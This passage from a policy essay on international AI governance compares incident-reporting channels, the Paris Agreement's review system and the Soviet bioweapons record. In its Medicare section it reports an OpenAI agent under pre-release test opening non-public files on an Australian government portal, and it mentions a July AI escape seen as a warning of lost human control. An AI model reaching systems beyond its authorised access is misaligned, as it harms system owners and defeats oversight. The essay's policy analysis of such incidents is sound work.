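A common form with fixed answers is easier to translate and compare than free text, and an official in a small country can complete it in an afternoon. But a regulator with one tester can tick the same box as one with two hundred. Free text reveals the difference, though it takes time to read, and hardly anyone read the biological reports. The best compromise is probably fixed answers for laws, sites and numbers of attempts, with a page of free text on how the authority ran its tests.

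### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Several existing arrangements already do part of this work, though none was designed for red lines.

| Channel | Who reports | Regular declarations | Incident alerts | Main absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | The two governments | None announced | Planned, with no public threshold | Every other country |
| Paris call | Companies | A public directory of test results, with no timetable | Promised | The US and Chinese governments, Google, Meta |
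| OECD framework | Companies | Yearly and public | None | Meta and the leading Chinese developers |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody; experts assess and governments talk | None from governments | None | The United States is sceptical |

The channel between Washington and Beijing comes closest to an incident report between governments. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal did not include chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

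The White House announced an agreement five days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which differ in only two respects. The American version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese version refers to AI. The governments also promise another exchange, "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one.

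Whether the exchange took place is unconfirmed. Taiwan's United Daily News (2026) reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November. Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Shenzhen eight days before that date, but the September texts describe a working exchange, not a conversation between presidents. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement included their understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

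Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In an earlier attempt, American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. That channel did not survive the change of president in Washington, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how it was staffed.

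Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the new dialogue, and United Daily News reports that officials are preparing it within the two countries' trade consultations. This gives it powerful sponsors, but a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks. Triolo suggested staffing the channel with technical specialists from the AI safety institutes or new regulators, who would be more likely to stay in their posts. In his view, the channel could remain useful when relations were tense, but how long it lasted would depend on how well both sides protected sensitive information.

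The larger obstacle is the lack of domestic reporting. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin write in Delo that leading companies in neither country currently provide the information such a channel needs. The White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways for the government to learn of breaches and hacking, but it isn't a regulator. In China, officials have visited AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models, so Beijing may learn a good deal informally. Until both countries require companies to report, each can pass on only what its companies choose to tell it or what its officials discover.

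Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the limit of what relations between the two countries allow. If so, the channel probably won't grow into a system of declarations, but it could still be valuable as a hotline, which requires far less trust.

### The Paris call and the OECD questionnaire

The Paris call for AI safety and security, announced on 9 November 2026, relies on commitments from companies. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, names six supporting governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It counts ten companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI, while Libnanews counts seven and also names Microsoft. Besides their promises on disclosing risks and shutting down models, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings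 and disclose what their most advanced models can do.

Some of this resembles the declaration quite closely. The tests should cover malicious use and loss of control, which several red lines address, and according to Libnanews the non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. But the companies would decide which results are sensitive unless someone else does. The prime ministers of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, and Japan's stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. That flexibility may attract more governments but make their results harder to compare.

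Missing signatories limit the call more than its wording does. The American and Chinese governments have not signed, and neither have Google and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic can still warn the French government of an incident, but no one in the American government has promised to check whether they do. BetaKit notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, has run its reporting framework for longer. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima process because Japan chaired the G7 that year. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire that companies can use to describe how they follow the code. It covers how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and govern themselves. The answers are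 public, and companies are supposed to update them every year.

Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but Meta and the leading Chinese developers did not. The framework's common questions, website and yearly cycle solve some practical problems that a red-line agreement would face. But companies answer largely in their own words and describe procedures more than results. A developer can explain how it tests for dangerous abilities without saying what it found. No government vouches for the answers. A state could use its companies' questionnaires as a first draft of its declaration, but its authority would have to add the tests and check the claims.

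### A UN office or a small club

The United Nations has two new AI bodies, and neither receives reports from governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess published research on non-military AI each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies and others. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in May 2027. An informal session of the General Assembly on 15 December is meant to build political support before the second meeting. Incident reports could help the panel. It called the July escape "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control, according to Biometric Update, but it has no power to ask OpenAI or the US government what happened.

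A UN office would include the countries that AI incidents affect as well as those that build AI. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, has made this argument in support of Singapore's proposed convention. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration. They say that countries without major AI companies are putting AI into public services and critical infrastructure but have no say in how developers build or release it.

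The two most important members want different venues. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 28 September that China values the central role of the UN and is also willing to continue its talks with the United States, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). The United States objects to the UN as a venue. If the office opened without the United States, it would not cover most of the leading developers.

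A small group of governments could keep secrets better and agree on a reporting form sooner. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. Biometric Update reports that 22 leaders signed, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore, but not those of the United States or China. The signatories' governments could start exchanging reports now, though the reports would mostly be about other countries' models.

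States don't have to send declarations and incident reports to the same place. Declarations are routine and mostly public, so a UN office could collect them and accept one from the United States whenever it chose to send it. Incident reports should go directly to the countries that need them, with a copy to the office. Governments accepted this arrangement for nuclear accidents in the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a state to notify the countries that an accident may affect, either directly or through the IAEA, and to provide the time, place and nature of the accident. This duty applies even between states that aren't allies or on friendly terms. With AI, it's harder to decide which countries to notify, because an agent can reach a server on any continent. When the developer doesn't know where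 its agent has been, the government should notify every country.

### The Medicare case

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this 84 days later, on 10 September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Biometric Update reports that the agent was taking part in a pre-release test, and an Australian government review later found that it had not accessed sensitive personal data.

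An incident report on the case might have looked like this.

| Field | Entry | Who could have supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when | An agent under test opened non-public files on 18 June | OpenAI from its logs, or the portal's operators from theirs |
| When the developer noticed | A date that decides whether the report was late | OpenAI |
| Which red line | Cyberattack, as a near miss | The American authority |
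| Who was affected | The Australian government; no sensitive personal data | OpenAI for the first part, Australia for the second |
| What the developer and the state did | Steps to stop the agent and close the gap | OpenAI and the portal's operators |

The incident in the third row is a near miss because opening some statistical files probably did not cause the serious harm needed to cross the Beijing scientists' red line. An agreement that required reports only when a system had clearly crossed a line would not have required a report of this incident.

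Existing law probably would not have required a report of the intrusion either. It probably met none of California's conditions for a report within 15 days, and the 72-hour reporting rules in New York and Illinois were not yet in force. The EU's code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is doubtful that this one was serious enough, and any report would have gone to Brussels.

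If one of these deadlines had applied, its starting point would have mattered more than its length.

| Deadline | Due date if the clock started with the intrusion | Latest date of discovery for a notice on 10 September to be on time |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 21 June | 7 September |
| 5 days | 23 June | 5 September |
| 15 days | 3 July | 26 August |

A reporting deadline that runs from the intrusion is unfair to a developer that honestly doesn't know about it, but one that runs from discovery rewards developers for not looking. If OpenAI had first noticed the intrusion on 8 September, 82 days after it happened, it could still have met the strictest deadline. Regulators could deal with this by requiring developers to review the logs of every test within, say, two weeks. If developers then had 72 hours to report and regulators had another 24 to pass the report on, Australia would have heard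 about the intrusion by 6 July.

The United States would have had to file, because OpenAI is an American company. OpenAI would have reported to a national authority, which would have notified the Australian government and sent a copy to the receiving body. The United States has no national authority with that duty, so in practice the report would have depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Australia should have filed as well, but it hadn't noticed the intrusion.

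Australia would not have learned anything from a channel between Washington and Beijing. Triolo's threshold would have been met only if the agent had entered a computer in the United States or China, and Chan's only if it had done serious harm. Any alert from Washington would have gone to Beijing, which would have had no duty to forward it. The United States might have told Australia as an ally, but it could have done that without the channel, and a country that was not an ally could not have counted on being told.

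None of the newer arrangements clearly fills the gap either. Prime Minister Albanese signed the Nordic leaders' call eleven days after his government heard about the intrusion, but the United States did not sign it. OpenAI has since promised early warnings under the Paris call, though Australia is not among the six governments that BetaKit lists. A rule like the one for nuclear accidents would have covered Australia regardless of what it had signed with OpenAI, as long as Australia and the United States had both joined. The rule might have helped others too. If OpenAI's staff had found the intrusion in June and Washington had circulated even a two-line notice, Hugging Face could have had a few weeks to prepare before the agents arrived in July.

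## Reviewing the reports: the Paris Agreement's system and its results

A report like the one on the Medicare intrusion is useful only if somebody reads it and asks about what is missing. Hardly anyone does this with the declarations on biological weapons. The Paris Agreement on climate has a full procedure in which experts and other governments question each country about its report, without any right to inspect. The first round is well advanced, so the procedure can now be judged by its results.

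### From pledge to stocktake

Under the Paris Agreement, each government alone decides what to promise, such as a 40 per cent cut in its country's emissions by 2035. The treaty calls this promise a nationally determined contribution. Governments must submit a new one every five years, and each new contribution should go further than the last. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, by contrast, governments negotiated binding targets for rich countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

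Every two years the government also files a transparency report, with an inventory of the country's emissions and enough information for others to see whether it is on course to meet its 40 per cent target.

A team of experts nominated by governments then checks whether the report follows the common rules, whether its figures are complete and how far the country has got with its plan. The experts sometimes travel to the capital to question officials, but they don't inspect power stations. The rules forbid them to judge whether 40 per cent was enough or whether the country's policies are adequate. Raiser, Çalı and Flachsland, in *Understanding Pledge and Review*, consider this the most important flaw in the system.

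Other governments then send written questions and ask more at a public session, which campaigners and researchers may watch but not join. Under the treaty, this exchange is meant to be "facilitative", so the tone is polite.

Every five years, a global stocktake assesses countries' collective progress toward the treaty's goal of holding warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C. The treaty's secretariat compiles the information, experts assess it and governments discuss the outcome. They are not allowed to judge individual countries, so a stocktake can show that the world is not on track to meet the goal, but not which countries are responsible. The first took place in 2023, and the next is due in 2028, according to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*.

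A compliance committee of 12 experts deals mainly with procedure. If a country submits no contribution or leaves out required information, the committee can ask why and make recommendations, but it cannot punish the country. If a country sets a target of cutting its emissions by 40 per cent and cuts them by only 10, the committee cannot treat that as a breach, because no state has a legal duty to meet its target.

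| Step | What the treaty requires of a state | What the state decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| National contribution | Submit one every five years and take measures aimed at achieving it | The target, and in practice whether to meet it |
| Transparency report | File every two years | When to file, for the poorest countries and small island states |
| Expert review | Undergo it | Whether to act on the experts' advice |
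| Questions from governments | Take part | How fully to answer |
| Global stocktake | Use the outcome to inform the next contribution | How much to change |
| Compliance committee | Nothing beyond the duties above | Whether to follow its recommendations |

### Who has filed

Contributions covering the period to 2035 were due in February 2025, and only about a dozen countries met that deadline. The UN asked for the rest by the end of September. By then, 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced a contribution, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. The latest counts come from UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a draft decision that governments discussed at the COP31 climate summit in Antalya in November 2026 but never adopted.

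| Stage | Parties by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| New contribution submitted | 167 |
| First transparency report filed (due at the end of 2024) | 140 |
| Expert review | 112 |
| Questions from other governments | 80 |

These figures are good compared with the Biological Weapons Convention's record of 113 reports in a year, especially since a climate report takes far more work. The legal duty to file has probably helped, along with money and training for poorer countries. But more than 30 of the transparency reports came late, after the UN's first summary of them in 2025, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026).

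Sixty of the countries that had filed were also still waiting for questions from other governments six weeks before the second reports were due, on 31 December 2026. The first reports covered 2020 to 2022, so governments are now discussing policies that are at least four years old. That delay may be tolerable for a power station that will run for forty years, but questions about an AI model from 2022 would come too late to be of much use.

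### What happened to the forecast

Before the treaty, some projections had the world warming by more than 4°C. The Antalya draft cites a fall to about 2.6°C today as evidence that the agreement is working. This comparison overstates the progress because the new figure assumes that every government keeps its promises, while the old one was based on where the world was heading. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which reports annually on the gap between pledges and goals, also estimates warming under current policies. Its 2026 figure is 2.8°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The earlier figures below come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025).

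| Year of estimate | Warming by 2100 on current policies | Warming if states keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.5–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

A fall from more than 4°C to 2.8°C is still a large improvement. It is hard to say how much of the fall the treaty caused, because solar and wind power grew faster than even optimistic forecasters expected. In e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, Bill Hare of the think tank Climate Analytics says the agreement "helped steer countries' policies and public expectations". Downs and colleagues would ask how many of those policies governments would have adopted anyway, and nobody can answer with much confidence.

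UNEP concluded in October 2026 that the world can no longer avoid substantially overshooting 1.5°C of warming. On the best path still open, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require global emissions to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but the pledges add up to a cut of 11 to 15 per cent. UNEP's summary, reposted as Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the shortfall in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes a year, compared with total emissions of 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their combined emissions by 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion.

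Governments were also not on track to meet the 2030 targets they chose for themselves when UNEP checked in 2025, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer*.

### When the United States left

In January 2026 the United States withdrew from the agreement for the second time. UNEP had estimated that this would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) says that the report's co-author Anne Olhoff blamed the worse outlook in 2026 on the withdrawal and on upward revisions of past emissions. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, but this was before the withdrawal took effect. The immediate causes were higher demand for electricity and a revival of coal power.

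The American withdrawal also affected the statistics. Mail & Guardian reports that the gap between what governments had pledged and what their policies would deliver appeared to shrink in 2026 largely because UNEP had replaced the American pledge with current American policies in its calculation. Without that change there was little progress. An office that published compliance rates for AI red lines could make the same mistake. If a country with several leading developers broke a ban and then left the agreement, the percentage of members in compliance would go up. The office should therefore also publish the share of the world's large developers that its members' reports cover.

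The Antalya summit showed another weakness. The treaty's parties decide by consensus, and they failed to agree on an overall decision. *COP31 climate change conference* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) notes more calls for reform afterwards. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that governments also failed to agree on further guidance about the features of national contributions and carried the item over to the next session. Eleven years after Paris, contributions are still hard to compare. The parties to an AI agreement should settle the form of the reports before the first one is due.

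### Reviews in other fields

Raiser and colleagues asked whether such reviews change what governments do. The first transparency reports were not yet due when they wrote, so they studied five older review systems in human rights, trade, labour and monetary policy. They chose systems with worldwide membership, a design similar to the Paris Agreement's and a reasonable body of research. They searched two academic databases, found 3,552 papers and kept 78 after screening. From each paper they extracted whatever had helped or hindered a review, then looked for factors that recurred in all five systems.

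| System | Where the information comes from | Who reviews it | What the research found |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Visits by its own staff | Its executive board | Trusted and well funded, but biased towards powerful members |
| World Trade Organization | The state and the secretariat | Other governments | Adds some pressure, but short of time and staff |
| UN Human Rights Council | The state, the UN and outside groups | Other governments | Real political pressure, though alliances affect it |
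| UN human rights treaties | The state, plus "shadow reports" from outside groups | Elected experts | States learn from it, but the advice is often vague |
| International Labour Organization (ILO) | The state | Experts, then governments, employers and workers | Works best alongside diplomatic pressure |

They found six such factors. Reviewers need accurate information, preferably from several sources, and enough staff to study it. The choice of reviewer also matters, because experts help a government learn, while other governments put pressure on it. Reviews have more effect when they are repeated and each one checks how the state responded to the last. Campaigners in the country can use the results if they are published. Recommendations have to be specific enough for a ministry to carry out.

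By these standards, the Paris Agreement does well on detailed information and publicity. It does badly on recommendations, because the experts are not allowed to judge whether a country is doing enough. Funding is also a worry, because the climate secretariat's budget was $203 million, while the IMF's was $1,186 million.

Raiser and colleagues acknowledge limits in their study. They did not grade the 78 papers by quality, and some of those papers explain no method. They also had trouble separating the effect of a review from the politics around it. None of the five systems requires states to keep raising their pledges, so the study offers little direct evidence about that part of Paris. They do cite a relevant laboratory experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which review influenced how much the players pledged, but the players' contributions often did not keep up.

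Raiser and colleagues concluded that the Paris reviews alone were unlikely to change national policy much. They thought the treaty might do better if public opinion, industry or the cost of clean energy changed. That prediction has held up fairly well. Clean energy has become much cheaper and projected warming has fallen, but the pledges are still far too small. This is discouraging for AI, because reviews can't be expected to stop a government from doing something it badly wants to do.

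### Tonnes of carbon and escaped models

Climate negotiators have an advantage over AI negotiators because outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use, industrial output and satellite readings. These estimates are rough. UNEP's total for 2025 has a margin of error of 5.5 billion tonnes either way, so nobody can say whether emissions rose or fell that year. This hardly matters for a target that takes decades to reach, because outsiders would eventually detect a large false claim. But they may have nothing to measure if an AI system copies itself to a rented server.

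If ten countries of equal size each deliver 95 per cent of the emissions cuts they owe, the world gets 95 per cent of the benefit. A ban on autonomous replication is different because one country's failure can defeat it. If ten countries each have an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping the ban for a decade, the probability that all ten keep it is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. A stocktake produces mostly averages, which would conceal a single country's failure.

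Letting each state set its own pledge makes no sense for AI red lines, because each might pick only the bans that require it to give up nothing. A government should not be able to promise, for example, 40 per cent fewer AI escapes by 2035, or to opt out of the ban on replication.

Safety effort is much more like emissions. A government can spend more on testing, hire more testers, run more attempts on each model and shorten the time developers take to check their logs. Governments can improve these things year by year and compare them with each other, and a poor country can reasonably promise less than a rich one. It makes sense to make the bans and the duty to report identical for everyone, and to let each government pledge how much effort it will put into enforcing them. States with large developers should have to pledge a minimum, because the climate record suggests that some governments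 would otherwise pledge very little.

The political scientist Thomas Hale, whom Raiser and colleagues cite, is more hopeful about pledges. He argues that flexible commitments let willing countries move first, and their experience makes it easier for others to follow. This could happen with AI safety if the first regulators published their test methods and the tools became cheap. It is less likely with a ban on something useful, because a state that held back might give its rival a larger advantage.

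### The argument over a Paris for AI

Some writers want to copy more of the Paris Agreement than this. *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* suggests that a binding global treaty may not be achievable because countries differ too much in their interests and technical capacity. It therefore proposes voluntary commitments, shared goals and accountability to other governments. The agreement would take effect in phases, with separate arrangements for different fields of AI and technical help for developing countries.

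The best argument for letting countries set their own targets is that more of them join. Kyoto's negotiated targets probably kept some large polluters out, while more than 190 parties joined the Paris Agreement, which let them set their own, as Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* points out. The article also cites a UN comparison of climate change and AI. In both, the costs fall unevenly and poorer countries need help to take part.

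But the same article lists serious objections. States can set weak targets and leave the work to others, and those that miss their own targets may hesitate to criticise others for doing the same. The United States and China may also be less willing to restrain themselves in AI than on climate, because each fears that its restraint would help the other. According to the article, most experts who compare the two fields would prefer a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to a treaty. The UN now has such a panel for AI, but the panel cannot ask a government about its report.

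Supporters can reply that the United States and China have cooperated despite their rivalry. They have backed each other's UN resolutions on AI, and in September 2026 they agreed on an incident channel. Supporters can also argue that a weak agreement that includes nearly every country is a better start than a strict one without the main powers.

That second reply is less convincing than it was in 2015. The United States was free to choose its own climate target and still left twice, so freedom to set the terms does not guarantee that a country will stay. A US exit would also do more damage to an agreement on AI red lines than to the Paris Agreement. Other countries' emission cuts still slow warming without the United States, but a red-lines agreement would not cover most of the leading developers.

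Pledges without a review, such as the Paris call on AI of November 2026, have critics too. CeSIA, one of the groups behind the Global Call for red lines, thinks the Paris call lacks a means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Paris Agreement is a poor model for the content of the red lines but a fairly good one for reviewing the reports. Its reviewers question every country about its figures on a fixed schedule. An AI agreement could keep that procedure and drop the rule against judging individual states. That rule protected governments' promised freedom to choose their own targets, which they would not have under a common ban.

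### A review procedure for red-line reports

States that host a developer or computing site above the reporting thresholds should be reviewed every year. A review every four years would be enough for other states.

| Stage | Who asks | On what material | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Staff of the receiving body | This year's declaration and the last one | Within two weeks of filing |
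| Expert questions | Six experts, or two for a state without large developers | The declaration, incident reports, national laws, company publications, news coverage and outside submissions | The next ten weeks |
| Questions from governments | Any party | The experts' draft and the state's written answers | A public session within five months of filing |
| Follow-up | Staff of the receiving body | The state's response to each recommendation | Six months after the session, and at the start of the next review |
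| Special review | The same experts | Incident reports from the developer's country and the victim's | Within 30 days of a full incident report |

The experts should go first so that governments have findings to ask about. At the ILO, experts identify the states that have broken the rules, and the political committee then puts pressure on them. The receiving body should choose its experts from people nominated by governments, excluding citizens of the state under review and anyone who works for a large developer. It should pay them from its regular budget, so that a review doesn't depend on which governments can spare a specialist.

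An AI review should accept reports from researchers, companies and victims, just as the human rights committees accept shadow reports from campaigners. Raiser and colleagues warn that governments come to resent a review that relies too heavily on their critics. The experts could address this by sending the state every outside claim they intend to use and publishing its reply.

For each entry in a declaration, the experts would say whether the available evidence supports it, contradicts it or is too limited to judge it. The evidence would often be too limited to judge a statement that no developer had crossed a red line, and the experts should be free to say so. They would also judge whether the national authority has the staff and powers to find out. Their recommendations should be specific enough for a ministry to act on and to be checked a year later, such as "require developers to review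 test logs within two weeks" rather than "strengthen oversight".

The state could correct errors and attach a reply, but it could not stop publication. The IMF needs a member's consent before it releases a report, and the Human Rights Council adopts its reports by consensus. Either rule would be a mistake here because governments with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to object. Experts would still withhold details that could help an attacker.

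The workload looks manageable. Suppose that 190 states join and ten of them host large developers or sites. Reviewing those ten every year, with six experts working four weeks on each review, would take 240 expert-weeks. The other 180 states would produce 45 reviews a year, and two experts working one week on each would add 90. The total of 330 expert-weeks equals about seven full-time jobs, plus a secretariat. Special reviews would add to this, and might add a lot in a year like 2026.

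Suppose that, in the Medicare case, the United States had joined and filed a declaration that mentioned no intrusion in Australia, while Australia had reported one. The experts would ask when OpenAI first noticed what its agent had done, whether any American authority knew before 10 September, and whether American law requires developers to check the logs of their tests. The United States could answer all three questions without letting inspectors into a data centre. If it declined, the body would publish the questions with the answers left blank.

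## False, late and missing reports

Experts who review a declaration can ask about an omission only if they have reason to suspect it. In the Medicare example, Australia's report revealed the American omission, but many breaches have no victim who files a report. A government may lie about a breach, learn of it months late, or never learn of it because the developer doesn't report it. Foreign officials can't easily tell these failures apart, because each results in a form with nothing alarming on it. The best-documented lie concerned the Soviet biological weapons programme, which continued for about seventeen years under the treaty that banned it.

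### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Within about two years its leaders had set up Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other medicines but worked largely on weapons. Its deputy head, Ken Alibek, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height in the late 1980s. Other estimates are lower, but still in the tens of thousands. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent during a wartime mobilisation. Many Soviet scientists believed that the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969.

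The civilian cover worked because biological work has so many innocent explanations. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to contrast biotechnology with missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

Outsiders got their first good clue from an accident in April 1979, when a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. Soviet authorities blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB seized hospital records. News of the outbreak reached the West within months. When the United States asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980, Moscow also blamed the meat.

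That story was plausible, because livestock in the region did catch anthrax naturally. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the American government consulted, at first thought it might well be true. In 1992 he took a team to the city, where they interviewed the victims' families and mapped where each victim had been. Nearly all had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these indicated that the victims had inhaled the spores. The team published its map in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak, and had needed access to the city to settle what had happened.

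The declarations did not help, because until 1991 the forms had no question about weapons programmes. The Soviet Union could give a laboratory's correct name and address and misdescribe only its purpose. Russia first answered the new question in 1992, and admitted to an offensive programme that had run from 1946 to March 1992.

By then defectors had made the programme hard to deny. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts obstructed them, and they left still suspicious. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, banned further work and said that the military had caused the deaths in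 Sverdlovsk. Alibek moved to the United States the same year and supplied much of the detail.

Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's facilities, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s before any foreigner entered the Russian military laboratories. The United States still accuses Russia of running an offensive programme, and Russia denies it.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) blames the Biological Weapons Convention's failure to detect the Soviet programme on its lack of verification and its reliance on self-reporting. That is fair, but detection was only part of the problem. From late 1989 the British and American governments had good evidence of a breach and kept it largely to themselves, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev. An office in Geneva that collected reports would have learned nothing about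 the programme from Moscow, and probably nothing from London or Washington.

Iran's secret nuclear work came to light in a similar way, but what happened next was different. As Wasil and colleagues recount, an Iranian opposition group exposed the work in 2002. The IAEA then carried out inspections and found that Iran had violated its obligations. Even with inspectors, the agency had needed an outside tip, but it could send them to investigate. Under the minimal model, which has no inspectors, the same tip would lead only to questions.

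### Complaining about another state

The Biological Weapons Convention gives a party that suspects a violation two options. Article V obliges the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. Since 1986, any party has been able to use it to call a formal meeting open to all parties. Article VI lets a party complain to the UN Security Council and submit its evidence. If the Council opens an investigation, every party must cooperate, but any of the five permanent members can veto one. The United States raised the Sverdlovsk case under Article V in 1980 but never took it to the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

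In 1997 Cuba became the first country to call a formal meeting. It accused the United States of releasing *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, from a plane over the province of Matanzas in October 1996. The plane belonged to an American anti-drug programme, and the American government said the pilot had released smoke to show a Cuban airliner where he was. The parties met in August, ten months after the flight. In December the British chairman reported that a definite conclusion was impossible because of the technical complexity of the subject and the time that had passed.

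Russia used both routes in 2022, a few months after it invaded Ukraine. It claimed that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, and both countries denied it. A meeting under Article V in September ended without agreement. Russia then made the convention's first complaint under Article VI and asked the Security Council for a commission of inquiry. On 2 November Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without the vetoes.

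Neither meeting had investigators who could establish the facts, so no government changed its opinion. The lack of investigators helps a government that makes an accusation for propaganda, since nobody can formally disprove it, but doesn't help one with a real grievance. The Security Council would be even worse for a complaint about AI, because the United States and China have most of the leading developers and both hold a veto.

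Delay would also do more damage, because ten months after an AI incident the developer may have deleted the logs that would show what its system did. The agreement could require a government that receives a complaint to immediately order the developer to preserve its logs. An honest government would then have the evidence to clear itself without anyone having to enter a data centre, though a dishonest one might not give the order.

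### What a clean report proves

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10 per cent of states are violating a ban. Violators file a clean report, one that admits to no breach, 95 per cent of the time. States that comply do so 98 per cent of the time, because now and then they make a mistake or report something that looks like a breach and isn't. The probability that a state with a clean report is a violator is then

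(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 9.7 per cent

Before anyone read the reports, the estimated probability that a government was hiding a violation was 10 per cent. A clean report barely changes that estimate, because dishonest and honest governments file almost the same report.

The example also includes an outside source, such as press coverage or intelligence, that exposes 40 per cent of violators and never accuses an innocent state. The table applies these rates to 1,000 hypothetical states.

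| | Violators | Complying states | Share of violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| States that file a clean report | 95 | 882 | 9.7% |
| States that file a clean report and that the outside source does not expose | 57 | 882 | 6.1% |

Although the outside source misses most violators, it reduces the share about twelve times as much as the reports do. Another source of the same quality would reduce the share to about 3.7 per cent, but only if the two were independent. A project small and secretive enough to escape detection by one would often escape the other.

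By the same numbers, five violators and 18 complying states would file reports that are not clean. A receiving body that treated every such admission as guilt would be wrong more than three times out of four, and it would lead honest governments to disclose less.

Real sources make false accusations too. If the outside source also accused 5 per cent of complying states, then among the states with clean reports it would accuse 38 violators and 44 innocent states. Pasechnik told the truth, but other defectors have lied. In February 2003 the American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim came mainly from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had made it up. UN inspectors were in Iraq at the time and had found no such laboratories. Without the inspectors, other governments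 would have had less reason to doubt Powell.

### What outsiders can see without permission

How much a receiving body could learn about AI therefore depends on how good the outside sources are. According to Harack and colleagues, a government working alone can see in broad terms what another country is doing, such as investing in computing and power supply.

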